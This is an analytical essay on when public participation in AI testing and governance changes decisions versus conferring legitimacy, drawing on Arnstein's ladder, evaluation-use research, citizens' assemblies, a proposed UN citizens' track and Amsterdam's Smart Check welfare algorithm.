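# When inclusive AI testing changes decisions and when it mainly confers legitimacy

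## What inclusive AI testing is, and what counts as changing a decision

In inclusive AI testing, members of the public, affected people or outside groups evaluate an AI system, or the rules it follows, as well as the developer's own staff doing so. It happens before release, when a developer wants to know how a product fails for people unlike its engineers, and after release, when outsiders help to judge complaints or watch for changes. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together industry, civil society and universities, covers both stages in *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, a tool for commercial developers. The sponsor is the company or public body that organises the testing. It usually has the final say on deployment decisions, meaning whether to launch, delay, restrict, change or withdraw the system.

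The main forms differ in who takes part and for how long:

- Surveys on model behaviour: a company asks several thousand people whether its chatbot should give opinions on abortion, and its staff turn the answers into a rule.
- Public red teaming, an organised event in which outsiders try to make an AI system fail so that someone can record the failures: visitors to a conference spend an afternoon coaxing a chatbot into giving out private data.
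- Advisory councils of affected people: benefit recipients meet every month with the welfare office that wants software to rank their applications by fraud risk.
- Citizens' assemblies, whose members come in by lottery so that the group resembles the population, hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations: a hundred residents spend four weekends on whether their police should use face recognition.

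Sponsors also pay others to design new procedures for public participation. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams to do this for generative AI. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, objected that the programme took much for granted, including that participation must scale and that its product should be abstract principles people agree on.

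There is a practical case for inclusive AI testing, apart from appearances. Gilman's *Democratizing AI* describes a food-service worker who lost his job in the pandemic and applied for unemployment insurance through a state website. The site required him to upload identity documents but did not fully work on a smartphone, which is how a third of low-income Americans get online. A few sessions with real claimants would very likely have exposed the fault. Matias and Price make a more ambitious claim, that people with direct experience of a system can improve the science of evaluating it, including what evaluators measure and how they interpret the results.

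*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) gives a rough picture of where outsiders take part in AI projects, using an atlas of 131 participatory projects compiled from public documents. Participants helped with evaluation in 57 of them, deployment in 33 and model training in 16. The atlas includes a project only if its documents described some way for outsiders to influence decisions, and it leaves out user testing that offered none. Because this rule excludes the clearest cases of participation without influence, the atlas is little use for estimating how common such participation is.

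### Arnstein's ladder

The usual vocabulary for how much power participants hold comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which sorts what officials called participation into eight rungs in three groups. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, an American federal programme for run-down urban neighbourhoods, and had seen officials use the word "participation" for almost anything.

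| Group | Rung | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen power | 8. Citizen control | Residents govern a programme and manage it |
| | 7. Delegated power | Residents hold the dominant say over a plan, for instance through a majority of seats |
| | 6. Partnership | Residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone |
| Tokenism | 5. Placation | Residents advise, and officials keep the right to decide |
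| | 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings |
| | 3. Informing | Information flows one way, from officials to residents |
| Non-participation | 2. Therapy | Officials try to cure residents of their supposed failings |
| | 1. Manipulation | Residents sit on rubber-stamp committees that lend support to a plan |

Consultation is in the middle group because officials don't have to act on what they hear. Arnstein accepted that asking people's opinions can be a legitimate step toward fuller participation, but she called it a sham when done on its own. Her example was a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about a Model Cities grant proposal that residents had no part in drafting. Faced with a hostile crowd, the organisers called for a show of hands on each component, such as who was in favour of a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours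 motherhood.

But one of Arnstein's examples, from Denver, fits the ladder less neatly. Planners there had assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to drop the education programme and create credit institutions instead. This was consultation, the fourth rung of the ladder, yet it replaced one programme with another. The ladder ranks exercises by how much power participants have to insist on a result. An exercise on a low rung can still change a decision, because sponsors sometimes listen when they don't have to.

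The upper rungs don't guarantee control over decisions either. Philadelphia's residents negotiated five of the eleven seats on their policy committee and the right to hold back any plan until the parties settled their differences, but federal law gave the city council a final veto. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and thought real programmes might need 150 rungs.

A participation exercise's rung on Arnstein's ladder depends on the rule about what happens afterwards, so it seems too quick to assign rungs by format, as people who apply the ladder to AI often do. For example, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) lists online surveys as a means to "consult" and citizens' assemblies as a means to "empower". But an assembly whose report a minister may shelve has reached only placation in Arnstein's terms, however well it deliberated, while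 a survey whose result bound the sponsor would rank above most assemblies. According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), many AI initiatives remain in the tokenistic middle of the ladder by this standard, with user surveys and one-off consultations that give nobody an enforceable right of influence.

### What sponsors do with findings

Researchers who evaluate social programmes faced a similar problem at about the same time, when governments commissioned their reports and then did not use them. Alkin and King (2016), in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, trace how the field came to separate three uses of a finding. In instrumental use, a decision-maker can point to the specific decision the finding served. In conceptual use, the finding changes how the decision-maker thinks about an issue, but no particular action can be documented. In symbolic use, which the sociologist Karin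 Knorr described in 1977, an official may announce an evaluation to signal that something is happening while postponing the real remedy. More commonly, Knorr thought, the official publicly cites findings to support a decision made for other reasons.

Donald Pelz, another researcher of the period, gave a test for distinguishing these uses. If the evidence persuades someone to adopt option A rather than B, the use is instrumental. If they have already adopted B and the evidence strengthens their belief in it, the use is conceptual. If they instead use the evidence to justify B to a legislature or the public, the use is symbolic. One red-teaming report can easily serve all three purposes. Engineers might delay a voice feature because of it, their managers might start to worry about elderly users in the next product too, and the press office might mention it at the launch.

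Alkin and King also separate the effects of an evaluation's findings from the effects of going through the evaluation. This distinction matters a good deal for public participation, because a sponsor needs an assembly to reach favourable conclusions only if it wants to cite them. If it only wants people to see that it held an assembly, it doesn't need any conclusions. Patton, in *Misuse*, quotes Marvin Alkin's list of the purely symbolic reasons for which clients commission evaluations: political gain, publicity, funding, delay, and avoiding responsibility. Alkin regarded these as misuse.

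Conceptual use is real, and possibly the most common kind, but it is hard to confirm. *An Evaluation Use Framework and Empirical Assessment* reports that most use in the agencies it covers was conceptual and that few of those agencies carried out specific recommendations, so counting only adopted recommendations will miss some influence. But a sponsor would also say "it shaped our thinking" if nothing had happened, and that claim is very hard to disprove. Symbolic use is no easier to establish. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for tracing research into policy, points out that officials may not admit to it and may not even be aware of it.

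### Legitimacy and participation-washing

Symbolic use gives the sponsor legitimacy, a word with two senses. In the descriptive sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if the people under it believe that it has the right to rule. In the normative sense, it is legitimate only if it meets some standard that justifies its power, whatever people believe. *Critical Responsiveness* frames the distinction as two questions, why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should. Researchers can study perceived legitimacy with surveys and experiments, but establishing normative legitimacy requires an argument.

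Some writers on AI emphasise perception. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as recognition, meaning an audience's judgment that someone exercises power rightfully. Yet it also calls for contestation that is "real rather than theatrical", and an audience cannot always tell the difference. The political theorist David Beetham offers a way to connect the two senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of people's beliefs, not merely when people believe in it. Suppose residents accept a fraud-detection system because they think the city changed it in response to their objections. If the city changed nothing, the system has perceived legitimacy but fails by the residents' own standard.

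An exercise that confers legitimacy can also change decisions. Gilman argues that people trust processes they understand and influence, so acceptance may be partly a by-product of real influence. Gilman also cites a 2008 National Academies review, which found that public participation in environmental decisions was associated, on average, with better results in both quality and legitimacy. Denver's planners presumably improved both their programme and their reputation by consulting the public. Because the two effects so often occur together, the useful question about any exercise is which one dominates, and when. The answer depends largely on timing. A sponsor gets credit on the day it announces an assembly, but any influence comes months later, when somebody has to act on the report. Gilman warns that if the sponsor made its choice before sending the invitations, the public will struggle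 to change it and its participation becomes tokenistic.

Participation-washing means taking credit for including people without giving up power. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of it in three settings, which they call participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

Participation as work covers people who label images, solve the picture puzzles that websites use to screen out bots, or correct a chatbot's mistakes, mostly without pay and often without knowing that they are improving a product. Sloane and colleagues want developers to recognise this labour as participation, because recognition would bring duties of consent and payment. Participation-washing here means calling the labour participation without meeting those duties. In consultation, the typical abuse is the performative workshop. Some cities require workshops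 before they approve a building project, and the experts hold them but disregard what they hear. Participation as justice means a long partnership in which communities help decide what gets built, and a company can use the language of partnership without entering into one. Bondre, in an essay from the Technical University of Munich, adds two more distortions. Developers may invite people only after making the core choices, or they may use a convenience sample in which educated, tech-savvy volunteers stand in for everyone else.

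### Five levels of change

To say that input "changed the system" can mean very little or a great deal. It helps to sort changes by what they usually cost the sponsor, from least to most:

1. Wording. The sponsor rewrites a notice, a label or a sentence in the chatbot's rules.
2. A design feature. The system gains an explanation of its scores or loses a data field that testers found unfair.
3. A condition of use. The system may run only with human review, say, or only for certain cases.
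4. Launch or no launch. The sponsor holds the system back, or withdraws it.
5. Who decides next time. Participants get seats, a veto or some other standing power over later decisions, as Philadelphia's residents did.

The order is a rule of thumb, because a new sentence in a chatbot's rules can alter millions of conversations, and a strict enough condition of use amounts to a ban. Still, it is useful to consider how much a change would burden the sponsor, because a sponsor that only wants to appear to listen will offer the least burdensome changes first.

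Research projects have mostly stayed at the lower levels. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 papers that reported participatory methods in AI design. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Eight gave them a say in the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds, and eight involved them with the aim of shaping the system's scope and purpose. None let them rule out AI as a solution, since each had begun as an AI project. None involved participants early on in discussing how the participation itself should work, which is about as close as a research project comes to the fifth level. In 68 projects, researchers aimed to elicit preferences or values, and 57 of those projects met their participants only once. Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who do this work. One said that "participatory" in practice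 tended to mean two hours, and the interviewees reported that they could often discuss how a system would go into use but not whether it would.

In Mushkani's later atlas, participants were involved in problem formulation in 85 of 131 projects, a much higher share than Delgado and colleagues found. The difference probably reflects how the projects were selected more than progress between 2023 and 2026. Mushkani looked for documented influence and found many community-led initiatives, whereas Delgado and colleagues took whatever research papers called participatory. Papers about prototypes are also an imperfect guide to what companies and governments do with systems they have already paid for.

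### Counterfactual influence

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what the sponsor did and what it would have done without the participation. Even a costly change doesn't show that participation had influence if the sponsor would have made it anyway.

Suppose a city housing department invites forty tenants to test a chatbot that handles repair requests. The tenants ask for a button that connects them to a person. Six weeks later the button appears, and the department announces that it listened. But before the first session, the department had signed a contract that required the supplier to add the button by that date. The announcement may be accurate, but the tenants' counterfactual influence was zero. If their request had brought the button forward from autumn to spring, their influence would have been getting it a few months earlier.

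Participation counts as substantive when a decision that matters to the participants would have been different without it. It is symbolic when it mainly affects how the sponsor or the decision looks. A sincere sponsor can therefore still run a symbolic exercise, as the housing department may have done.

To apply the definition, an outsider needs a decision trace, which documents the path from a participant's input to a specific decision and gives the reasons. Such traces are scarce. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) reviewed the documents of four urban AI projects and found that they described participation mostly in narrative form. The paper proposed a public ledger that would link each contribution to a change in the system and to a test that anyone could rerun on later versions. Such a ledger would be better evidence than a press release, but it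 would not settle the housing department's case, where the request and the change are both on file and the deciding factor is a contract from before the tenants arrived. Cases like this make influence hard to measure, and three problems of attribution recur.

The difficulty in the housing department's case is that changes may already have been planned. In principle, Pelz's test deals with this by distinguishing input that moved the sponsor from B to A from input that arrived after the sponsor had settled on A. In practice, only the sponsor knows what it had settled on, and it has an incentive to remember its plans as more open than they were. Dated documents from before the consultation are therefore better evidence than interviews conducted afterwards.

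Even when the record is complete, a strict counterfactual test can give the wrong answer if more than one cause was sufficient. In 2019 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilized building in Brooklyn, planned to replace the tenants' keys with face recognition. As Gilman recounts, the tenants protested in public, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan. If the protests alone would have been enough, and so would the complaint, then the landlord would have dropped the plan without either one. By a strict counterfactual test, neither changed the decision, which is absurd.

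Evaluation researchers disagreed in the 1980s about what counts as influencing a decision. Carol Weiss asked whether an evaluation had been the only basis for a decision, or at least the overriding concern, and by that measure found little use. Michael Quinn Patton defined influence more broadly and found much more. Alkin and King report Alkin's explanation that Weiss had worked on large national programmes, where information comes from many sources, and Patton on small local ones with few people involved. An AI company's decision to drop a product usually resembles Weiss's cases, since bad press, a nervous customer and an advisory board's objection may all come in the same month. Weiss's standard is too strict for that situation. It seems fairer to ask whether the objection was one of the causes and whether the people deciding weighed it.

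Some proposals are also never made because people expect a refusal. Surveys in poor American neighbourhoods in the 1960s repeatedly found that mothers most wanted "tot-lots", small playgrounds for young children. Arnstein thought the finding nearly worthless because the women did not know their options and assumed they might get something if they asked for little. She suggested that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. A city that built every tot-lot could have claimed to adopt all its residents' proposals, even though they had never proposed what they might have wanted more.

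AI projects reproduce this whenever the decision to build the system is not open to discussion. Bondre observes that refusal feels out of scope when funding and timelines are set on the assumption that the project will produce a technical product. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes a county child-welfare system where dissent about the system's premise dropped out before participation began. A high rate of adopted suggestions may then mean only that participants had learned which suggestions would be accepted.

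Anticipating objections can also lead decision-makers to act in the participants' favour. American federal agencies must publish an environmental impact statement and take public comment before major projects, and Gilman notes that the prospect can lead them to abandon projects the public would probably dislike. This is perhaps the most valuable kind of influence, and it happens before anyone has commented. It can also go unrecorded. If a company shelves a feature because it expects its advisory council to object, the council's minutes won't show an objection.

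## Citizens' assemblies and what governments did with their recommendations

Governments were seeking advice from groups of citizens chosen by lottery decades before any company asked the public about chatbots, so there is a longer record of what governments did with the advice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, keeps a database of these groups. It holds 733 cases from 34 countries between 1979 and 2023, according to the OECD's *Innovative public participation*.

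Česnulaitytė, in *Key trends*, counted 282 deliberative processes in OECD countries up to October 2019, of which only six were citizens' assemblies in the full sense and 115 were citizens' juries or panels. A jury works much like an assembly but averages only 34 people and four days. Cost is probably one reason juries are more common, since an assembly cost about €1.8 million on average and a jury about €67,000. General statistics about "assemblies" therefore mostly describe smaller panels.

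### From the lottery to the recommendations

The sponsor sets the question, and organisers usually select members through a two-step lottery, inviting people at random and then choosing a representative group from those who accept. An OECD overview divides the rest of the process into four phases. Members first agree on the values that will guide them and hear from experts and interest groups. They then weigh the evidence with facilitators' help and look for common ground. Next, they draft recommendations in their own words. Finally, the public authority responds to each recommendation and gives its reasons.

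The deliberative processes in the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) took an average of 3.7 days of meetings spread over six or seven weeks, which is less time than people tend to expect.

Assemblies differ most in how they draft their recommendations, which affects how closely the final text reflects what members intended. Often members write nearly all of the text and nobody edits it. In the Irish assembly of 2016–18, the secretariat wrote the report with input from members, sent it to a smaller group of them for comment, and then asked the whole assembly to validate it. The French climate convention of 2019–20 brought in legal experts so that its proposals could go straight to parliament for debate.

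The recommendations are normally advisory. The OECD takes the usual view that an elected authority must respond and explain what it accepts and rejects, but need not accept everything. There is a reasonable case for this, since voters can remove a minister who makes a bad decision but have no such power over assembly members, who are chosen by lot and leave when the assembly ends. An assembly also considers one question at a time, while a government has to fund the recommendations from the same budget as everything else.

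Authorities are often lax even about their duty to explain. Officials discussed the recommendations face to face with participants in two thirds of the 103 cases with data. Only a quarter of cases included a direct follow-up, beyond the public response, to tell participants how the authority had responded. A meeting at which officials receive a report can take place months before anyone decides anything.

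### Ireland: from an assembly to a referendum

Ireland's assembly had 99 randomly selected members, and its best-known subject was abortion. The eighth amendment to the constitution banned abortion at the time, and politicians had argued over it for years. The members heard experts and campaigners, deliberated, and recommended changing the amendment and holding a referendum, which Irish law requires for any constitutional change. Parliament had set up a special cross-party committee to consider the assembly's conclusions. Voters repealed the ban in a referendum in 2018.

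This is a much better decision trace than most assemblies leave. It includes a specific recommendation, a committee whose job was to receive it, and a public vote on the same question. The vote matters because it took the final choice away from the sponsor, and once the referendum was under way, ministers could no longer quietly drop the idea.

The vote also meant that the assembly could have influence through the public. An exit poll of 3,779 voters, reported by the OECD, found that 66% had heard of the assembly. It also found that 70% knew that the members were randomly selected and 76% knew that experts had informed them. Both figures are higher than 66%, so they presumably cover only those who had heard of the assembly. If so, a little under half of all voters knew that the members were ordinary citizens chosen by lot. Observers told researchers that having such people present the findings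 helped to counter disinformation in the campaign. That is plausible, but it is the impression of people who watched the process closely, and an exit poll about awareness can't show that anyone voted differently.

It is even harder to know what would have happened without the assembly. After so many years of argument, a referendum might have come anyway, later or with a different question. It is fair to say that the assembly was one of the causes, and that politicians who had avoided the subject found it easier to act once they had a citizens' recommendation. Other recommendations from the same assembly produced no change, so the abortion case doesn't represent its whole record, although advocates of assemblies often cite it as if it did.

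### France: "without filter"

The French climate convention began with a larger promise from President Emmanuel Macron to pass on its proposals "without filter". Drafting the proposals as legal text was meant to help keep that promise. Officials can change a plain-language recommendation when they turn it into a bill, and the OECD observed that a text already in legal form leaves them less room to do so.

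But parliament can amend or reject a bill even if the government submits it unchanged, so a president could keep a promise to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter" and still see little of its programme become law. Members who took that phrase as a commitment to adopt their proposals had been promised less than they thought.

Counts of how many of the convention's proposals France carried out differ. They can differ widely without any factual error, because they depend on several choices made before counting.

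The most important choice in measuring adoption is how to count recommendations that were partly adopted. If an assembly asks for free buses for everyone under 25 and the city makes them free for everyone under 18, the mayor will list the proposal as carried out, the members may call it rejected, and a cautious researcher will put it in a middle category. Researchers also have to decide whether an announcement counts or only action, and when to check, since a measure that is "in progress" in the first year may be law or abandoned by the third. They also have to decide what counts as one recommendation. If a government adopts the five cheap parts of a six-part plan to insulate homes, it scores 83% if each part is counted separately, but could score zero if the plan is counted as a single recommendation.

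The same problem arises in much simpler cases. In 2014 Melbourne's council asked a panel of 43 residents for advice on its A$5 billion ten-year financial plan. The OECD writes in one part of its account that the council accepted 10 of 11 recommendations (91%), and in another that it accepted 95% of the proposals.

Melbourne is still one of the better examples of how a sponsor should respond to a panel's recommendations. The panel met six times over four months, and the council took seven months to review its advice. The council then invited the panel and the wider public to the announcement of the plan, and pointed out which parts had come from the panel. An annex printed the recommendations in the residents' own words next to the council's reasons. Outsiders can use it to check each recommendation without relying on anyone's count of how many were accepted, but they can't tell from it what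 the plan would have contained without the panel.

### The OECD's figures on implementation

In 76% of the cases for which the OECD had data, the authority implemented more than half of the recommendations. In 36% it implemented all of them, and in 11% it implemented none.

These percentages come from 55 of the 289 cases that the OECD had collected. The other 234 had no information on implementation. If the authorities in all 234 had ignored most of the recommendations they received, the share that implemented more than half would fall from 76% to about 15%. If they had all adopted most of them, the share would be about 95%. Neither extreme is likely, but the data alone can't rule out most of the values in between.

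The missing cases are also unlikely to resemble the known ones, and this selection bias pushes the figure up in two ways. First, councils publicise the recommendations they adopt but seldom announce that they have shelved a report. Second, the OECD relied on members of Democracy R&D, an international network of people who organise, study and advocate these processes, for detailed data about their own projects. This can bias the data without anyone hiding anything, because organisers are more likely to stay in touch with sponsors that liked the results, and so more likely to know what those sponsors did next.

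The OECD calls for more data before anyone treats the conclusion as robust, and it raises the possibility that authorities "cherrypick", accepting only proposals that are cheap or already fit their agenda. It is less careful to distinguish accepting recommendations from implementing them. Its text describes the 55 cases as ones where authorities implemented recommendations, but the heading of the accompanying chart uses "accepted". A council facing an election can accept a recommendation several years before implementing it.

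The percentages are also shares of processes rather than individual recommendations, so a process would count as a success even if the authority adopted 51 minor recommendations out of 100 but not the one the members cared about most.

Evaluations don't fill the gap either. Of 89 processes with information on evaluation, 67% used an exit survey of participants and 7% had an independent evaluation. An exit survey can show whether the facilitators were fair and whether people felt able to speak, but not whether the process influenced the sponsor's decision, because the sponsor usually hasn't decided by the last day of the meetings.

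When the OECD does claim that an assembly changed outcomes, the evidence can be thin. Its example is a 2014 jury of 47 people in South Australia on how cyclists and drivers could share the roads safely. The OECD credits the jury's recommendations with helping to cut fatal and serious injuries by 28% "from their high in 2012". The jury met two years after that high, so some of the fall may have come before it sat. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whatever anyone does, so some of the fall probably had nothing to do with the jury.

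### Which proposals Spanish local authorities adopted

A better method is to choose the processes first and then find out what happened to their proposals. Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) did this for local government in Spain in *Cherry-picking participation*. They used web searches and surveys of municipalities to list participatory processes in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid, then sampled at random within categories such as region, town size and type of process. The final sample had 39 processes from 25 municipalities, all from 2007 to 2011. They took at most 20 proposals from each process so that a single long list could not dominate, for a total of 611. In 2014 they traced each proposal through official documents, media reports and 162 interviews, and set aside those where key informants contradicted each other.

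The sample consisted of participatory budgets (in which residents decide how to spend a set sum of public money), strategic planning exercises, citizen advisory councils and one-off consultations. Most were not assemblies with members chosen by lottery, so the results apply to such assemblies only to the extent that authorities treat their advice the same way as advice from these other processes.

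The authorities fully implemented 36% of the proposals. The rest split almost evenly between those they modified or partly implemented and those they rejected or never acted on. A mayor who counted the modified and partly implemented proposals could therefore report that the town had acted on two thirds of what residents asked for, while an opponent who counted only full implementation could put the figure at about a third.

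Font and colleagues then estimated how the chance of full implementation changed with the features of the proposal and of the process that produced it:

| Feature | Less favourable case | More favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Support inside the authority | 17% (politicians and civil servants did not both give strong support) | 46% (both did) |
| Cost | 24% (high) | 49% (low) |
| Fit with existing policy | 26% (challenged it) | 42% (did not) |
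| Money from outside the authority | 31% (none) | 49% (available) |
| Quality of the process | 24% (no facilitators, outside consultants or good information) | 45% (all of these) |
| Type of process | 30% (other types) | 51% (participatory budgeting) |

Prior agreement within the authority had the largest effect, followed closely by cost. The town's size, wealth and experience of participation had no significant effect. The last of these is a little surprising, because one might expect a town with a long participatory tradition to be more responsive.

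This finding makes adoption rates a poor measure of influence. The proposals most likely to be adopted were those that officials already liked, and Font and colleagues think many of them would probably have gone ahead even if no resident had asked. Residents may therefore have changed very few decisions, whether the adoption rate is 36% or 76%. The 17% figure is better evidence of influence because it covers proposals that authorities carried out in full even though they lacked strong support from both politicians and civil servants. Residents' demand is most likely to have changed the decision in those cases.

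Most of the study's weaknesses would make the authorities look better than they were. Font and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-run processes left no documents and so never reached their list, and that local officials supplied much of the information. The judgment that a proposal had "challenged" existing policy also generally came from people interviewed three to seven years later. By then, a proposal that had been carried out, such as a cycle lane, may no longer have seemed radical to them. If that happened often, the study overstates how much fit with existing policy mattered, because the outcome would have affected how proposals were classified.

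The result on quality also has two possible explanations. Good facilitation and information may produce better proposals, which authorities then adopt. Or an authority that already intends to act may be more willing to pay for facilitators. Font and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, treating the money spent as a sign of commitment. If they are right, hiring better facilitators won't make a sponsor more responsive, but whether it hired them still gives outsiders some evidence of its commitment.

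Participatory budgeting did well because the authority gives up some of its freedom to refuse proposals before it receives them. It sets the money aside before the residents meet, and selected residents often help oversee the spending. This arrangement seems easier to copy.

### A permanent assembly in German-speaking Belgium

Most assemblies dissolve once they have reported, so no one has the standing to ask what happened to their recommendations. A few sponsors have dealt with this by calling the members back. In 1997, Dakota County, Minnesota, reconvened a 24-person jury to review how officials had interpreted its advice on land use. The jurors voted electronically on whether the county's plan reflected that advice.

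The German-speaking region of Belgium, Ostbelgien, has gone further and made citizen deliberation permanent. Its parliament must respond to the recommendations. Česnulaitytė notes that such permanent bodies can choose their own subjects or take up ones that citizens or the government propose. A minister who convenes a one-off assembly can pick a question to which every likely answer is tolerable, whereas a body that chooses some of its own subjects can raise matters the minister would rather avoid.

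Parliament can still refuse a proposal under the duty to respond, but it can't ignore one. A politician who dislikes a proposal has to reject it in public and give a reason. That may deter some refusals, and it leaves a record that others can check, though the record doesn't show whether parliament would have acted anyway. The evidence on results is much weaker than the evidence on design, because the OECD had recorded only one use of this model up to October 2019, too few to compare its adoption rate with that of ordinary juries.

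The idea has nevertheless spread. Chwalisz's *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* describes models for officials who want something more lasting than a one-off exercise. The OECD counted 22 such permanent arrangements in 2020 and 41 in 2023. Most are local or regional.

### Taiwan's assembly on fraudulent advertising

In 2024 Taiwan held an online assembly on fraudulent and deepfake advertising, and the legislature then passed a law to address the problem. On its face, this is the clearest case of a citizens' assembly changing the rules for AI.

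The order of events is only weak evidence that the assembly influenced the law, because officials may have planned the law already, just as the housing department had already contracted for its chatbot's button. But if officials had not yet settled who should be liable for a fake advertisement, the assembly's members could still have decided the most important part. Finding out would require comparing drafts of the bill from before the assembly met, clause by clause, with the recommendations and the final text.

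The Spanish results are a reason for caution here, because Font and colleagues found that authorities were most ready to adopt proposals that were cheap and had support inside government. Officials are likely to support action against deepfake scams, and rules on advertising put most of their costs on companies instead of the treasury. A recommendation that the government stop using one of its own systems would be a much harder test of an assembly's influence.

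### The proposed citizens' track at the United Nations

Researchers and civil society groups now want to bring citizens' assemblies into international AI governance. They propose a "citizens' track" for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly established and the United Nations (2026) describes as a platform for governments and stakeholders to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (MLex, 2026) reported that the groups launched their proposal on the sidelines of that meeting.

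In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies proposes linking local community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to the Dialogue and to the AI summit due in Geneva in 2027. The leaders of these forums would create "docking points", places in their procedures where they would hear and consider the conclusions of public deliberations around the world. Davies argues partly that AI governance without public participation will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. That is a sensible way to persuade diplomats, but they would only have to hear and consider the conclusions, whereas Ostbelgien's parliament has to reply.

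As of late 2026, the citizens' track has no known formal status in the Dialogue. It is a campaign supported by several dozen groups, with the organisation Connected by Data as its interim secretariat. Davies (2026) reports in *Citizens' Track on AI Governance* that the campaigners held a workshop on next steps the day after the launch, in the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. At the end of July, the Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations on how the next Dialogue could support such a track, and in September it was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

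The Dialogue's output so far offers little support for a citizens' track. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as global divides in AI, capacity and infrastructure, the protection of human rights and children, and cooperation among governments and other stakeholders. A citizens' track is not among them, though CADE's notice is short and may have left out a passing mention. Participants at a Geneva event that the Global Network Initiative helped to organise complained that international AI forums had succeeded in getting people to talk but had not made clear how anyone's input shaped the outcome.

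Even a formal place in the Dialogue would leave citizens far from any deployment decision. Ireland's assembly advised a parliament that could call a referendum, and Melbourne's panel advised a council with a budget. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and is mostly advisory, so a government or company would still have to adopt the recommendations of any assembly attached to it.

The campaigners' next opportunity is the second Dialogue. It is set for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, and the UN has named the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The co-chairs were still working out the roadmap in mid-November, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), so the campaigners had time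 to ask for a formal link to the Dialogue before the agenda was fixed.

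## Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm

Amsterdam's Smart Check system (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) picked out which welfare applications the city should investigate. Before it went live, the welfare department consulted benefit recipients, who advised the city to drop it. The city changed the design and carried on, then dropped the system twenty months later.

Outsiders know a good deal about the project because MIT Technology Review, the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated it together, with the city's cooperation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints the MIT Technology Review story. Goelzer's *Slimme Check* (2024), written for the research site Openresearch.amsterdam, gives the city's account.

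### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. This can delay payment. According to figures from a city policy adviser, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection, since people who receive too much welfare have to repay the excess.

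Amsterdam's officials had reason to be careful. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over it in 2021. The city had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

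Smart Check used 15 characteristics of an applicant, including assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file, to calculate a risk score. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the cut-off as 0.56. Applications that scored higher went to an investigator, who first checked whether the case deserved attention. A different employee made the final decision on the benefit. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each characteristic contributed to a score. Its developers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

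The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to learn which characteristics were associated with problem applications. If past investigators had been harder on one group, the model could reproduce that bias, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. The training cases were also unrepresentative of applicants in general. More than half were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

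### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council consisted of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, and could advise the city on welfare whether or not the city asked. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and explained the data, the purpose and the bias analysis. The members were still unconvinced after two more meetings. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had helped found the group Women on Welfare in the 1970s, told the reporters that everyone was against Smart Check.

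In March 2022 the council formally advised the city to stop. It argued that treating age as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory. It also called the system disproportionate, because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and the city would process every applicant's personal data to find them. Finally, it objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

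The developers then removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, and used fewer variables than they had planned. The Pulitzer Center and Openresearch.amsterdam accounts both attribute these changes to the council. The council's influence is fairly easy to trace, since it named year of birth and the developers removed it. They might have done so later anyway, because they were trying to keep demographic factors out of the model. But age was apparently still among the variables when they presented the project to the council, which suggests that they had not yet seen the problem or had not thought it serious.

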